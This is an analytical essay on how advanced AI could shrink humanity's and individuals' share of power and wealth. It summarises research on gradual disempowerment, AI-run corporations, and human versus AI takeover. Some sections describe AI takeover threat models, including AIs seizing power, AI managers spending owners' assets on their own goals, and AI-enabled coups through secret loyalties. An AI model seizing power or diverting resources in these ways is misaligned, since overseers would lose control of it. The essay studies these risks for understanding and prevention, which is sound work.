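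Depending on soldiers and police also limits what a ruler can do to everyone else. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". A government that badly mistreats the families its soldiers come from risks a coup, and individual soldiers can refuse to shoot. An automated force removes both risks.

The best historical evidence in the paper comes from "rentier states", whose governments live mainly on revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes. Citizens who pay no tax tend to be less involved in politics, and the government can use its money to keep the loyalty of the army and the elite. But the oil money still goes to people, so these states support the prediction that citizens will lose influence to rulers, which leaves *H* unchanged.

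For *H* to fall, AI systems have to gain influence at the expense of the rulers and owners too. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause this. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than its rivals, and a government that relies on human officers may fall behind other governments. This gives both a reason to keep delegating, and eventually the people at the top no longer understand what their organisations are doing. This part of the argument is more speculative, since nobody has ever been able to run a state without human officials.

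One objection is that people never fully controlled institutions. Even in a liberal democracy, a majority of citizens cannot reliably force a particular company to switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company. Some of the powerlessness that Kulveit and colleagues describe therefore already exists, and AI adds to it by removing the bargaining power people had from being needed.

Government payments could replace lost wages, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would only shift the burden. People would depend for their income on a state that no longer needed revenue from them. In the table, citizens receive their remaining 3% only as long as the rulers are willing to pay it.

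### A company that keeps its human worker

Two commenters debated online whether gradual disempowerment would really take power away from humans. One, here called the sceptic, thought some humans could stay in charge if people solve alignment. The other, here called the pessimist, thought competition would remove them anyway.

The pessimist compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. Company A employs one person for $5,000 and spends the other $5,000 on five AI workers. Company B spends all its money on ten AI workers. If the person does as much as one AI, B gets ten workers' output for what A pays to get six. Even if every AI is obedient, investors prefer B, which cuts its prices and uses its profits to buy more AI workers until A goes bankrupt.

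The example gives good reason to think that A's employee will lose the job. It does not show that humans lose control, because B may have human owners. If B does, A's owners and employee have lost out to other people, and *H* is unchanged.

A human in charge also adds proportionally much less to a large company's costs. One director on $5,000 a month adds only 0.1% to the bill for 5,000 AI workers at the same prices. Delays while AI workers wait for the director's approval may cost more than the salary, but the director could set general goals and leave daily decisions to the AIs. So price competition threatens human workers far more than it threatens a few human owners and directors.

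The sceptic imagined a different pair of companies, two AI developers with equal starting resources. The first wants power for AI systems descended from its own, while the second wants its own people to control as much as possible. The sceptic gave the second company a random lead of between minus three and plus three months, so that small differences in timing would not decide the result.

If alignment is solved, the second company can use its rival's strategy while giving up little more than the resources needed to keep its people alive, and its chance of winning is close to 50%. If alignment is not solved, the company might delay by a month to work on it. It is then still ahead in two cases out of six, and if the extra work succeeds half the time, its chance of winning with aligned AI falls to one in six, a third of the original chance. The sceptic, however, saw this as an ordinary failure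 to align AI, made worse by a rival that did not care, and did not think "gradual disempowerment" described it well.

The sceptic suspected that the real disagreement was about whether keeping humans in control causes a single loss or losses that continue forever. If one of two equal companies loses a tenth of its resources once, it still has 47% of their combined total. If human control instead keeps its annual growth one percentage point below the other's, its share falls to little more than a quarter after a century and keeps falling.

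They also disagreed about the cost of supporting everyone else. The sceptic put the cost of feeding all of humanity at about 1% of today's GDP, and expected this percentage to fall as the economy grew. The pessimist answered that food alone is a low standard, and that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would cost roughly all of today's GDP. Both can be right, since today's GDP would be 1% of an economy a hundred times larger.

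The sceptic claimed only that some humans could keep control and cheaply support the rest. The sceptic did not deny that everyone might soon be out of work, and said the argument shouldn't reassure a typical person. The pessimist took the claim to mean that most humans would lose control, and feared that power would end up with one to three people, perhaps chief executives who never aged and became more corrupt over time.

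By this point the two no longer disagreed much. The sceptic holds that *H* can stay high, but that the individual reading is false for nearly everybody. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, who cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for the same position, calls gradual disempowerment a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself". Whether a future owned by a handful of people is worth much to everybody else is a separate question.

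### A nation that supports its citizens

The pessimist still doubted that such an arrangement would last. A nation that spends everything on power might outgrow one that pays its citizens a basic income, just as Company B drives out Company A.

How much this matters depends on how the payments grow. Suppose Nations A and B start with equal capital, earn 20% on it each year and reinvest whatever they do not spend. Nation B spends nothing on its citizens. The table shows A's share of their combined capital after 50 years.

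| What Nation A spends on its citizens | A's share after 50 years |
|---|---|
| 1% of its income in the first year, then the same amount every year | 49.7% |
| 1% of its income every year | 47.9% |
| Half of its income in the first year, then the same amount every year | 33.3% |
| Half of its income every year | 1.3% |

Promising citizens a fixed standard of living works like the sceptic's one-time cost, even when it is very expensive at the start. Nation A's share falls to a third and then stays there, because the payments become small compared with its income. Promising citizens half of all future income is a permanent cost, and it eventually leaves Nation A with almost nothing relative to its rival.

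If both nations spend half of their income on their citizens, each keeps a 50% share, just as if neither had spent anything. So if they both agree to support their people, neither loses ground to the other. The pessimist accepted that cooperation might require fairly little sacrifice but was not sure it would happen. Every ruler's AI would have to recommend it, and every ruler would have to follow that advice.

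The pessimist thought that a single ruler with aligned AI would be more secure, unless there was a revolution or the ruler's values changed. But "each nation keeps its share" is a poor goal for citizens in any of these cases. Both nations keep 50% even when neither pays its people anything. If only Nation A pays its people, the winnings go to whoever controls Nation B.

### Corporations run by AI

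Human owners and directors could still have run both of the pessimist's companies. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own but AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. It is mainly meant to give courts a legal entity to hold responsible when AI agents cause harm, since an agent can copy itself or vanish before anyone works out what it did.

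A public record would list the owners' names. The human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key, and any AI holding the key could spend the company's assets or settle its lawsuits. The manager could also give other AIs narrower permissions, such as making purchases of up to $100.

An A-corp's wealth formally belongs to its human owners and counts towards *H*. Whether it does in practice is less clear, because the owners and the AIs may want different things. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to have goals that generally match those of their senior AI managers. If a manager gives the key to AIs with other goals, they are likely to waste the company's money, and such companies will fail.

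In a footnote, they consider what happens when those goals differ from the owner's. The owner might take all the assets as dividends and close the company. But if the company is doing well, the owner might prefer to pay the AIs "salaries" by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own purposes.

Suppose A-corps hold 10% of the world's wealth and let their AIs use a fifth of that in this way. The AIs then hold 2% of the world's wealth for themselves, and *H* is two points lower than the figure calculated from ownership records. The other 8% belongs to the owners in a meaningful sense only if they can take it out whenever they want, even if the manager would rather keep it. Otherwise, they have only the dividends the manager chooses to pay.

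Competition might weaken the owners' position over time. An A-corp that pays no dividends will grow faster than an equally good one that pays them, so the largest A-corps may well be those whose owners rarely withdraw anything. Owners lose no influence by leaving money in the company as long as they can still withdraw it, but they may not find out that they have lost that ability until they try to use it.

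The wider public also bears some of the risk. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners can generally lose only what they have invested. If an A-corp worth $1 million causes $5 million of damage, its victims could be left with $4 million of the loss, unless a court makes the owners pay more.

Arbel and colleagues respond to the objection that successful A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment. They argue that the gains from automating human work have to go somewhere, and that without A-corps they may well go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or allow an A-corp to grow only if it has a good record.

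Taxes like these could give a share of the wealth to people who own no A-corps. But they would also make governments depend on A-corps for revenue, much as rentier states depend on oil. Citizens would be relying on their votes when the state no longer needed their taxes or labour. Public records of ownership would help them, because governments can tax wealth more easily when they know who owns it.

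Ownership records would not show how much of an A-corp's wealth its AIs control for their own purposes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, along with how much AI systems spend without supervision. Otherwise, national accounts could record an A-corp's entire profit as income for its human owners, even if its AIs had already spent part of it on themselves.

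## What humanity's share is worth to people who hold none of it

Suppose one person ends up with humanity's entire 99% share and an unaligned AI has the other 1%. Humanity has kept its total, so the collective reading is true. Now suppose the AI ends up with everything. Everyone else owns nothing in either case. Anyone who tells them to care about humanity's share has to explain why it matters to them whether another person or the AI owns that 99%.

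In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. When a parent hires a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parent's values direct it, and the children are what the parent values. Carlsmith expects machines to outcompete human labour almost everywhere, but human values could still direct the machines. Nobody needs the labour of a person who holds none of humanity's share, and she has no resources to direct machines herself. She can only hope that the winner values her, as the parent values the children.

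People who think someone with no share would do better under a human winner usually appeal to shared values, generosity, or the chance that the winner will improve with time.

### Do people want the same future?

The argument from shared values has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The winner will use the world's resources to create a future he thinks is good.
2. People have similar ideas of a good future, at least after careful thought.
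3. An unaligned AI's goals have little to do with those ideas.
4. So the outsider will find more to like in the human's future than in the AI's.

In an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) questions the second premise. He starts from a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pessimistic writer on AI risk, that value is "fragile", meaning that a very powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong goal could produce a worthless result. If the goal omits people's dislike of boredom, for example, the future might be one perfect experience repeated forever.

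A small error can matter this much because two goals may lead to similar results in ordinary situations but very different ones when someone pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith illustrates this with the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line a passenger takes. Further on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

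This reasoning applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repeated bliss, or happy lives spent in a simulation, and by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the universe if they ran it. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might empty it of life.

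Selfishness causes a simpler problem. Bob and Sally can have identical tastes and still want incompatible futures, because each wants good things for themselves.

People might come to agree if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Doubt about such agreement, taken to its limit, would lead each person to trust only themselves, and only as they are today, since reading a book might change their values. Carlsmith explores that position without adopting it, and thinks a great many humans would do far better than an AI that wants only paperclips.

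The researcher Katja Grace, whom Carlsmith quotes, gives a reason to doubt that value is so fragile. A face without a nose doesn't look like a face, but software that learns from pictures of faces almost never leaves out the nose. Similarly, the errors that would ruin the future may be ones that hardly anyone would make.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay offered a different reason for optimism. What one person wants can include other people getting what *they* want. If the winner wants this, the outsider's values don't have to match his. Another commenter imagined a world where all people want tasty food for themselves and don't care if others starve. They could still agree to build an AI that feeds everybody, but only because each of them has some say in what gets built. A winner who already owns everything doesn't need anyone's agreement, so the outsider needs him to care about her at least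 a little.

### What a little generosity is worth

The argument from generosity assumes that the winner cares a little about other people, that the economy has grown enormously, and that his own projects don't use up all his wealth. A tiny fraction of that wealth could then make everyone else rich.

Let *G* be the size of the economy as a multiple of today's, and let γ be the fraction of it that the winner gives away, divided equally among everyone else. If the population stays the same, each outsider receives γ × *G* times today's average income. Suppose an income of *w* times today's average is worth *w*/(1 + *w*) to someone who wants a comfortable life. Having nothing is then worth 0, today's average is worth 0.5, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. The table shows the results when *G* is 1,000. Its last column is for an outsider who cares about what happens to the universe and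 values only the part that the winner gives up.

| Winner gives away | Outsider's income (today's average = 1) | Value to someone who wants comfort | Value to someone who cares about the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.1 |

If the winner gives outsiders 1%, an outsider who wants comfort gets 91% of the best possible life, while one who hoped to see the universe put to good use loses 99% of what they hoped for. Two outsiders can therefore agree about everything the winner will do and still disagree about whether it is a disaster.

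The outsider does not know in advance how generous the winner will be. Let *p* be the chance that he gives away γ, and *c* the chance that he is cruel and makes her life *L* times as bad as the best life is good. If he is neither, she gets nothing. For someone who wants comfort,

expected benefit = *p* × γ*G*/(1 + γ*G*) − *c* × *L*

With *G* still at 1,000, an 80% chance of a 1% gift is worth 0.73. If there is also a 2% chance of cruelty and *L* is 10, the total falls to 0.53. At a 7.3% chance of cruelty, the total is zero, and she would do just as well under an AI that killed everyone painlessly. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a small chance of cruelty can cancel out a large chance of generosity.

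The formula also applies if an AI wins. An AI that cares very slightly about people might leave them a small part of the universe, and Carlsmith mentions a debate about how likely that is. He also asks why, if human wants are limited, nobody could build an AI whose wants are limited too. A human winner is better for the outsider than an AI winner only if *p* is higher or *c* is lower for the human.

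Generous people also tend to favour those close to them. One of Carlsmith's commenters expected most people to use power as badly as a British lottery winner whom a tabloid accused of spending £9.7 million on drugs and parties. According to a reply, the man had in fact given £1 million each to his mother, aunt and sister, and £1.4 million to his ex-wife. These gifts to family came to 45% of the money. One tabloid story proves very little, but if one person came to control the universe, almost nobody would be related to them, so generosity towards family would help few people.

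### Would the winner improve?

A bad start would matter less if the winner later changed his mind and could still reverse his early decisions. To change his mind, he has to be able to learn, and something has to show him that he was wrong.

Someone who owns everything might treat people better than past rulers did, because he is more secure. Those rulers often mistreated people because they feared rivals or wanted more wealth, and he has neither motive. He could also ask AI advisers for the truth, which courtiers were often too frightened to tell.

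But a sole ruler decides whether to ask for advice, and he may have chosen advisers that flatter him. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay wrote that he knew how to reflect well only among many equals, and that he would not trust even himself with unlimited power. A sole ruler would have no equals to reflect with. Another commenter expected that some people could be trusted with absolute power, but that no one could identify them beforehand.

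Concentrated power also removes a way to correct mistakes that doesn't depend on the ruler's character. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that humanity is most likely to reach a very good future if some people come to hold roughly the right moral views and then trade with everyone else. Someone who cares about wild animals could buy a galaxy for them from someone who doesn't want it. That trade is impossible if one person owns every galaxy and nobody else has anything to offer. A companion piece, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, lists intense concentration of power among the obstacles to futures built on trade and compromise.

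### Human takeover compared with AI takeover

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He calls the piece a rough research note and is not very confident in it.

He first argues that AI systems are nicer than people on average. He found that the models of early 2025 seemed more patient, honest and selfless than most humans, and he thinks training explains why. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. Developers try to reward only good behaviour, and they can watch a model far more closely than society can watch a person.

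However, an AI that seizes power is not an average AI. Suppose we score how good an agent's values are, and human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI scores average 1, but we know less about them, so their standard deviation is 3. If only agents scoring below −1 seize power, the humans who do so average −1.5 and the AIs −2.8. The AIs that seize power are worse than the humans who do, even though AIs are better on average, because a larger share of AIs have extremely bad values.

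Davidson thinks this overstates the problem with AI. Whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on how much it respects laws, property and other people's freedom, and less on what it would do with the world afterwards. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good values. In the extreme case where an AI's decision to seize power is unrelated to its other values, the AIs that take over still have an average score of 1.

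The humans most likely to take over have dark-triad traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). Some of them might hurt people out of sadism or revenge, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. This gives the human a higher *c* in the formula above. He also worries that a human would make catastrophic mistakes that a much more intelligent AI would avoid, for example in dealing with threats.

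Davidson's strongest doubt about his own view concerns how developers will train later systems. They may train them mostly on automatically scored tasks such as programming, and an AI trained this way might mainly want to make steady progress and avoid anything unnecessary. If it took over, it could use much of the future for things with no value to people. Davidson still expects it would care somewhat about being helpful and honest.

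| What to find out | Human takeover is less bad if | AI takeover is less bad if |
|---|---|---|
| What did training teach the AI to want? | Productivity for its own sake, or something alien to people | Things that people recognise as good |
| Why did the AI seize power? | Its training failed completely | It learned good values but not obedience |
| What is the human like? | Ruthless only while he has rivals | Sadistic or vengeful |
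| Does the human listen to AI advice? | Yes | No, and he blunders |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that various people had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The claim about niceness is the weakest part of Davidson's case, because a chatbot that is kind in conversation has not had a chance to take over anything, and neither have most kind people. His point about cruelty seems stronger, because many rulers have been cruel and it is hard to see why an AI with strange goals would care about revenge.

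There are many people Carlsmith would rather see take everything than an AI that makes paperclips. He would prefer them less strongly if extreme power drove people's values as far apart as the fragility argument suggests. But he thinks much of the danger comes from letting anyone, human or machine, take everything. People have never all wanted the same things, and they live together partly because nobody has been strong enough to ignore everyone else. He doesn't think a balance of power is enough, since a world of rival AIs making staples and thumbtacks could have no dictator and still have no living humans. People with good values also need enough power to protect what they care about, which is much less than all the power.

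### When the winners only want to expand

Most people could lose their share without a coup. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith asks what happens if everyone has a perfectly aligned AI and some people's values make them more likely to win.

His extreme case is a value system he calls "locust-like", a name he came to regret. Those who hold it want only to grow and consume as fast as possible, and have no other use for resources. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn nearly all of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. Someone who wanted to live in the galaxy would not do this, and neither would an AI that wanted to turn it into paperclips.

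Anyone could copy the plan, but strategy-stealing still fails here because copying it would destroy what most people want the resources for. Suppose two groups of people set out from the same place at the same time, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. If one group travels 1% faster, it gets every galaxy on the way. *H* stays at 100% throughout because both groups are human, but the people who wanted to do something with the galaxies get none.

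The same thing can happen more slowly in an ordinary economy, where people who cared only about growth would gradually gain on everyone else without *H* falling. Carlsmith mentions other advantages that depend on a person's values. Someone willing to lie has more options, and someone who never stops to ask whether a plan is wrong can act sooner.

If everyone were wasting resources in a race that nobody wanted, an agreement to end it would solve the problem. Carlsmith expects people to get better at making such agreements as their technology improves. But people who enjoy the race for its own sake have no reason to agree to end it. Others would have to prevent them from gaining power, perhaps by limiting space colonisation or forbidding anyone to create agents with these values. Whoever enforced these rules would need great power over everyone else, and could become the sole winner that the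 outsider has reason to fear. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this control, and he calls the trade-off scary.

The danger may be smaller than his example suggests. He admitted to a questioner that it was slightly unfair to pick the most competitive values imaginable, since nobody may ever hold them. Someone who commented on the transcript guessed that there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, in which case people could keep their own galaxies. By that estimate, leaving the expanders alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

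A future full of expanders might also have some value. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, so they would be conscious if consciousness comes with intelligence. But this value would be little help to the outsider, who contributes nothing to their growth.

### How likely is control by a few?

In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) considers how a small group could come to make all the important decisions about the future. The world is still far from this. By her figures, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

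She expects AI to remove one of the main obstacles, the need for many willing people to carry out large projects. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. With enough AI workers, a small group could run projects on that scale without persuading anybody. Davidson discussed a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and explained how AI could let tiny groups seize power. Hadshar describes several ways this could happen. A government might train its military AI to obey one official instead of the law. A developer might give its systems a secret loyalty that persists after the army starts using them. A country with a large lead in hacking might take over another country's weapons.

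A company could also become rich enough to make governments irrelevant, or control what people know. In a fictional scenario by Hadshar, two AI companies plan a merger that would give them 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger. The two companies made most of the advisers, which argue persuasively that it is in the national interest. Each route makes the others easier, since money buys political influence and control of information helps protect both.

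Hadshar also describes opposing forces. Competition could keep good AI systems cheap and widely available, and the leading developer may never get far ahead. Most powerful people would lose if one rival took everything, so they have a reason to prevent it. A group that seized a government would still be far from controlling the world. She does not put a probability on the outcome.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI in late 2025, over three rounds in which the experts could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Those who rated "power centralization" gave it an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, close to the highest average for any risk, 3.49. They put the chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 at 18% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), or 11% if governments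 and companies took sensible, affordable precautions. Of all the experts, 23.5% named it among their top three concerns, and only weapons and cyberattacks ranked higher.

The 18% covers more than the chance that one person or a small group will rule the world. Saeri and colleagues' definition of the risk includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which could be catastrophic without anyone taking control. Their threshold for catastrophe is more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hadshar puts the wealth of the three richest men at over $1 trillion, so losing a tenth of it would be about enough to meet the threshold. The estimates also stop in 2030, and most ways a few people could end up with everything would probably take longer.

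## Whether only the individual reading entrenches inequality

Under the individual reading, each person keeps exactly their current share over the long-run future. This would make inequality permanent even if no one seized power, because neither work nor luck could change anyone's place between richest and poorest. The collective reading looks harmless by comparison, because it would still hold if people divided humanity's total equally.

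Of the two readings, only the individual one logically requires entrenched inequality. That difference is a poor guide to what would happen, because a future can satisfy the collective reading and still be permanently unequal.

### Two parts of inequality

Economists can measure how much inequality lies between groups and how much lies within them. One way uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that is high when many holders have similar shares and low when a few have nearly everything. For shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it is

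*E* = *s*₁ ln(1/*s*₁) + *s*₂ ln(1/*s*₂) + …

and a holder with nothing adds zero. The econometrician Henri Theil showed in 1972 that total entropy equals the entropy between groups plus the weighted average of the entropies within them, a result that *The Divergence Index* (2015) sets out. Here the groups are humanity, with share *H*, and an unaligned AI that counts as one holder. If person *i* has a fraction *p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ/*H* of what humans hold, then ln(1/*h*ᵢ) = ln(1/*H*) + ln(1/*p*ᵢ), and the total splits into

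*E* = [*H* ln(1/*H*) + (1 − *H*) ln(1/(1 − *H*))] + *H* × [*p*₁ ln(1/*p*₁) + … + *p*ₙ ln(1/*p*ₙ)]

The first bracket is the human–AI part, which depends only on *H*, and the rest is the within-human part. The table gives both parts for the four invented holders, who start with 60, 25, 10 and 4%.

| Entropy | Frozen | A and D trade places | Equalised | Gathered in one hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human–AI part | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
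| Within-human part | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.372 | 0 |
| Total | 1.058 | 1.058 | 1.428 | 0.056 |

The collective reading fixes the top row but not the within-human part, which can take any value from 0 to 1.372 with four people, or from 0 to about 22.6 with eight billion.

Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares but not on who holds them. The human–AI part would also be 0.056 if the AI had 99% and humans had 1%, so a constant figure does not prove that humanity has kept its share.

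The more familiar Gini coefficient does not split in this way. *The Census and the Second Law* (2017), a paper about allocating seats in the US House of Representatives, points out that the Gini can fall even when inequality rises within every group and stays the same between groups. Under a few standard conditions, only two measures have within-group parts that are independent of the between-group part. The first, Theil's T, is the highest possible entropy minus the actual entropy, and it weights each group by what it owns. The other, Theil's L, weights each group by its population, but it becomes infinite if anybody owns nothing, so it can't be used for the gathered future.

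### A floor under every share

If humanity's total share stays constant and a law guarantees that nobody's share will ever fall below its present level, then nobody's share can rise either. Let *h*ᵢ be a person's present share and *h*ᵢ′ their later one. The guarantee means that no difference *h*ᵢ′ − *h*ᵢ is negative, and the constant total means that the differences add up to zero. Every difference must therefore be zero, so *h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ for everyone.

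If *H* is constant, "nobody loses" is equivalent to the full individual reading, because D cannot go from 4% to 5% unless A, B or C loses some share. D could gain the AI's 1% if humans won it, but then *H* would rise.

A lower floor would let part of each share change hands. If the law guarantees nine tenths of each present share, 9.9 of humanity's 99 percentage points can move. D could then reach 13.5% and overtake C, but A would keep at least 54% and always come first. If the law guarantees only half, D could reach 51.5% and A could fall to 30%.

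People who are not yet born have no present share to protect. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a future with eight billion people who were alive before AI transformed the economy and no longer age, and 92 billion who came later. If the eight billion kept exactly their present shares, the other 92 billion would own nothing, and ownership would be far more unequal than it is today.

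The floor may still benefit a poor person who is alive now. The law that stops D from overtaking A also stops A from taking D's 4%. In the earlier example of unequal growth, the combined wealth share of everyone but the rich person and the AI fell from 50% to under 1% in a century, and a floor would have prevented that. A floor therefore helps the poor if wealth would otherwise have concentrated, and hurts them if it would have spread.

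Guaranteeing each person's share also helps only those who have something to lose. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Guaranteeing a share of zero would give them nothing, and a guarantee that covered only property would not replace lost wages.

### The same inequality with different owners

When A and D trade places, the individual reading is false, but none of the entropy figures change.

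*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* imagines such a change on a national scale. Shares and property titles change hands in a government database. The private shareholders of the arms manufacturer Raytheon are gone, and its board now consists of generals and members of Congress. The AI that runs the company is aligned, so it does what the new board wants and goes back to building missiles. The old shareholders have lost their holdings, but for somebody who never owned shares, one small group has replaced another.

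How bad this is depends partly on who can reach the top. If a lottery reassigned the four positions every generation, each family could expect an average of 24.75% over the long run, though at any moment one family would have fifteen times as much as another. If only A and B swapped, C and D would be as stuck as they are in the frozen future. Inequality lasts in both versions even though individual shares do not stay fixed, so the individual reading is not the only one that entrenches inequality.

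### AI that works for present owners

Suppose governments try to protect humanity's total by requiring every AI system to work for a human. No AI can hold anything for itself, so *H* stays at 100%. The rule does not specify which human, but the obvious candidates are the people who own the systems now. Each system then protects and increases its owner's fortune, against other people as well as against any rogue AI.

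*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares humanity's future position with that of European landowners, who controlled most capital and politics before the Industrial Revolution and lost their dominance within a century or two. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper replies that the result would have been different if industrialists and workers had been reliably aligned with the owners of capital. If landowners held X% of the capital, then X% of industrialists and workers would have devoted themselves entirely to making landowners richer. Real industrialists worked for themselves, and many ended up richer than the landowners. The commenter was arguing that humans could keep most capital in competition with AI, but the same argument implies that old fortunes could survive competition from new ones.

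*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* explains why money does not already have this effect. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000. His rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much better funding for most of its history, but SpaceX is now far ahead. Rich people struggle to recognise the most talented people, who are scarce and often prefer to work on their own projects. With AI, anyone who can pay for enough computers can run copies of a top researcher, and those copies have no projects of their own. A talented outsider then has little chance of beating someone who started with more money.

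Alexander, replying to that essay, summarises a further step in its argument, which is that equally good AI investment advice would give everyone about the same return and so keep shares of wealth roughly fixed. A policy that aimed only to protect humanity's total share would then unintentionally preserve each person's share too, as in the individual reading.

This need not happen, because AI systems could answer to someone other than their owners. If they answered to an elected government, voters could still change who owns what. Alexander wonders whether anyone is asking the government to check whether AI models' instructions put the company or the government first when the two conflict. He thinks companies and governments will each always prefer AI that obeys them.

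Keeping humanity safe could also remove what has reduced inequality in the past. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality, for the finding that every large reduction has come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Any serious programme to protect humanity's share would rightly try to prevent all four, so people who wanted a more equal world would need a peaceful method, and those have a weak record.

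### Concentration under a collective guarantee

After the Soviet Union collapsed, ordinary Russians received shares in state companies. They largely sold these shares cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, uses this as a warning about resources in space. The owners were all human throughout, so guaranteeing humanity's total share would not have prevented that outcome.

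The post responds to *AI 2040: Plan A*, an optimistic scenario whose epilogue lets people trade their claims on distant galaxies. Those who were rich before advanced AI buy up other people's claims and keep them permanently. The post proposes a ban on selling, leasing or borrowing against such claims, like existing bans on selling organs. The ban would guarantee each person a minimum share that even they could not give up. In this setting the individual reading counters growing inequality, because everybody would start with a claim, and it would entrench equality if those claims were equal.

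Shares can also concentrate without anyone selling them, because some fortunes grow faster than others. Large families used to slow this down. If a fortune is split among four children, and each of them splits their part among four more, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. But if a family's wealth grows about 4.7 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, its share roughly quadruples in thirty years (as long as it is still small), so each of four children can inherit as large a share as the parent started with. Alexander doubts that inheritance will matter much, since some of the very rich will divide their fortunes among thousands of children and others will not.

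A commenter on the July post expects inequality beyond a certain point to reinforce itself, as rich people use their wealth to get laws that favour them. In the extreme case, one person holds all of humanity's 99%, which still satisfies the collective reading. Inequality is then about as entrenched as it can be, because nobody else has the resources to change it.

### What people do if they expect a freeze

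The practical results of the collective reading depend on who directs the AI systems and what laws apply to them. The individual reading preserves whatever distribution exists when it takes effect, but the prospect of it could change that distribution first. People who believe that shares will be frozen have a strong reason to grab as much as they can beforehand. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* expects people to make reckless bets and oppose any safety measure that might delay a payday. It cites jokes about having only a few years to "escape the permanent underclass" as early signs of this. The distribution that was eventually frozen could be much more unequal than today's. Basing the guarantee on shares at a past date would weaken the incentive to grab more now, though people who had gained since that date would fight it.

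The guarantee might also fail. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that expecting present property rights to survive a transition to very powerful AI shows a lack of imagination. If they did not, today's distribution would not be entrenched, but the poor would also lose the floor's protection.

### A fixed slice of a larger economy

Many people would accept a frozen share if the economy grew enough. A small country with 100,000 people and 0.001% of the world's income receives roughly $1.1 billion a year, or $11,000 per person. If the world economy becomes a thousand times larger and the country keeps its share, its income rises to $1.1 trillion, which is 1% of today's world income, and each citizen gets $11 million a year. A country with 10% of the world's income still gets ten thousand times as much as this one, just as before. Even if the small country's share fell by nine tenths, its people would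 be a hundred times richer than they are now.

Alexander makes a similar argument about savings in *Open Thread 415*, which restates his post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* in plainer terms. After hundredfold growth, $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million. This assumes the savings grow as fast as the economy, which is the individual reading, but his conclusion does not depend on this assumption. If the growth takes fifty years and the savings grow five percentage points a year more slowly, they still reach about $240,000. The saver would be nearly ten times richer, though their share would fall to about a tenth of what it was. He admits that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

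The aristocracy's decline is the usual historical comparison. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* explains that the new wealth came from factories and railways, and that landowners could not easily buy a part of every new business. Many founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outside investors never got much of the gain. If the old owners keep half of their share in each generation, they have about 3% of their original share after five generations.

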